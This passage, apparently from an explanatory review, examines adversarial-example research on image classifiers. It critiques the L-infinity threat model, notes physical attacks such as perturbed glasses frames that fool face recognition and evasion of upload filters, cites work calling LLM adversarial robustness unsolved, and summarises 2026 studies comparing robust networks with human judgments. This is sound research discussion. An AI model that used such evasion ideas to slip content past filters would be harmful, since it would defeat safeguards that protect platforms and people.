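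The L-infinity limit does a poor job of picking out the errors that matter. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can crop it, tilt it, add a border or take another photograph, because nobody compares the upload with an original. Keeping every pixel value within 8 levels of one particular file would make the job harder. The limit has a purpose if the attacker alters somebody else's picture on its way to the classifier and the owner must not notice. Even then, the owner would be no more likely to notice the whole picture shifting by one pixel, which the limit forbids.

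Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker who works with physical objects can't set individual pixel values in the image a camera records. They describe a 2016 attack on face recognition that made large changes, but only to the pixels on a pair of glasses frames. Such an attack is feasible in a street, but its changes are far outside any usual ε. *Ares* (2022) attributes the lack of interest among people who build machine learning systems to the threat model in most earlier research, and quotes a survey in which one organisation said that the subject "looks futuristic". The survey records opinions and doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

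Defenders of the definition can reply that a classifier that fails under a strict limit also fails under a looser one. An attacker who can edit an image file freely can also make changes of at most 8 levels, and so can use any L-infinity adversarial example. Low robust accuracy therefore shows that a classifier is vulnerable under any threat model that includes these small changes. However, as the results for other norms showed, a classifier with high robust accuracy may still fail against attackers with more freedom.

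The other reply is that security is only one of several reasons Carlini and colleagues give for studying the problem. Another is that small changes can reduce a system with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, far below even the most uninformed person. That suggests that the system makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people, and it makes robustness a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Studying robustness for this reason requires a test with exact rules that a program can check, which the three conditions provide, but doesn't require a realistic attacker.

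The case for solving the simple problem first is less convincing because the field has not solved it. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem and say that progress on it has been slow, often because evaluations lacked rigour. Researchers have meanwhile moved on to large language models, where Rando and colleagues think the problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their argument supports using the L-infinity definition as a practice problem, because despite its faults, everyone can agree on whether a given image meets it, but it gives no reason to think that a solution would transfer.

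### Do more robust classifiers agree with people?

If robustness measures how far a network's decisions are from human ones, networks with higher robust accuracy should agree with people more. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

Reznik and colleagues used four robust ImageNet networks and built images that two of them labeled differently. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image-generating network, until one classifier labeled the output with high confidence as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and for each image ten of them chose between the two labels.

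| Who predicts a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images built to divide them from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images built for other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other participants, on all images | 85.9% |

The first row looks worse than it is because the two networks disagree on each image. A person's choice therefore matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. One network could still have been much closer to people than the others, but none was, even on images where all ten people agreed. The other rows are better evidence of a general gap, since nobody had built those images to mislead the networks being tested. The 17 additional networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one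 another 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people among those 17 networks. With so few networks, all near the top of the same ranking, the experiment could have missed a moderate link. It also included no undefended networks, so it can't show whether robust training brings a network closer to people than ordinary training does. And the images aren't small alterations of photographs. Reznik and colleagues say the results are not a failure of robustness within a norm limit, because training for that kind of robustness places no direct constraint on the classifier far from natural images.

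Salvatore and colleagues asked how large a part of image space a network assigns to a class. For each class they considered all valid images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient towards the class. They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²)

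Here λ_1 to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is D if the samples vary equally in every direction, and 1 if they all lie on a line.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for the natural photographs in a class it was about 10. Most of the samples looked like noise. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. For a few classes, the samples from those networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and those classes had the lowest ratios. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They propose that this gap causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every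 image.

They derive the causal step only for a simplified model, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random place in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, this falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. The distance is an L2 distance and the model is far simpler than a network, so for real classifiers the evidence is a correlation.

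Part of that correlation may come from the threshold of 0.9. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of 95% or more, while the robust ones typically give it 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore admits most of the images that an ordinary network classifies correctly, but only those to which a robust network assigns an unusually high probability. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant would change which images pass the threshold without changing any labels, so the network would have exactly the same adversarial examples.

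The human side of the comparison is also narrower than the network's, because the figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, not all the pictures that people would accept as a cat. People still recognise a cat after a one-level change to any of the 3,072 pixel values, so the set they accept also extends at least slightly in every direction. A direct test of the hypothesis would train networks to give confident answers on a narrower set of images and check whether their robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.
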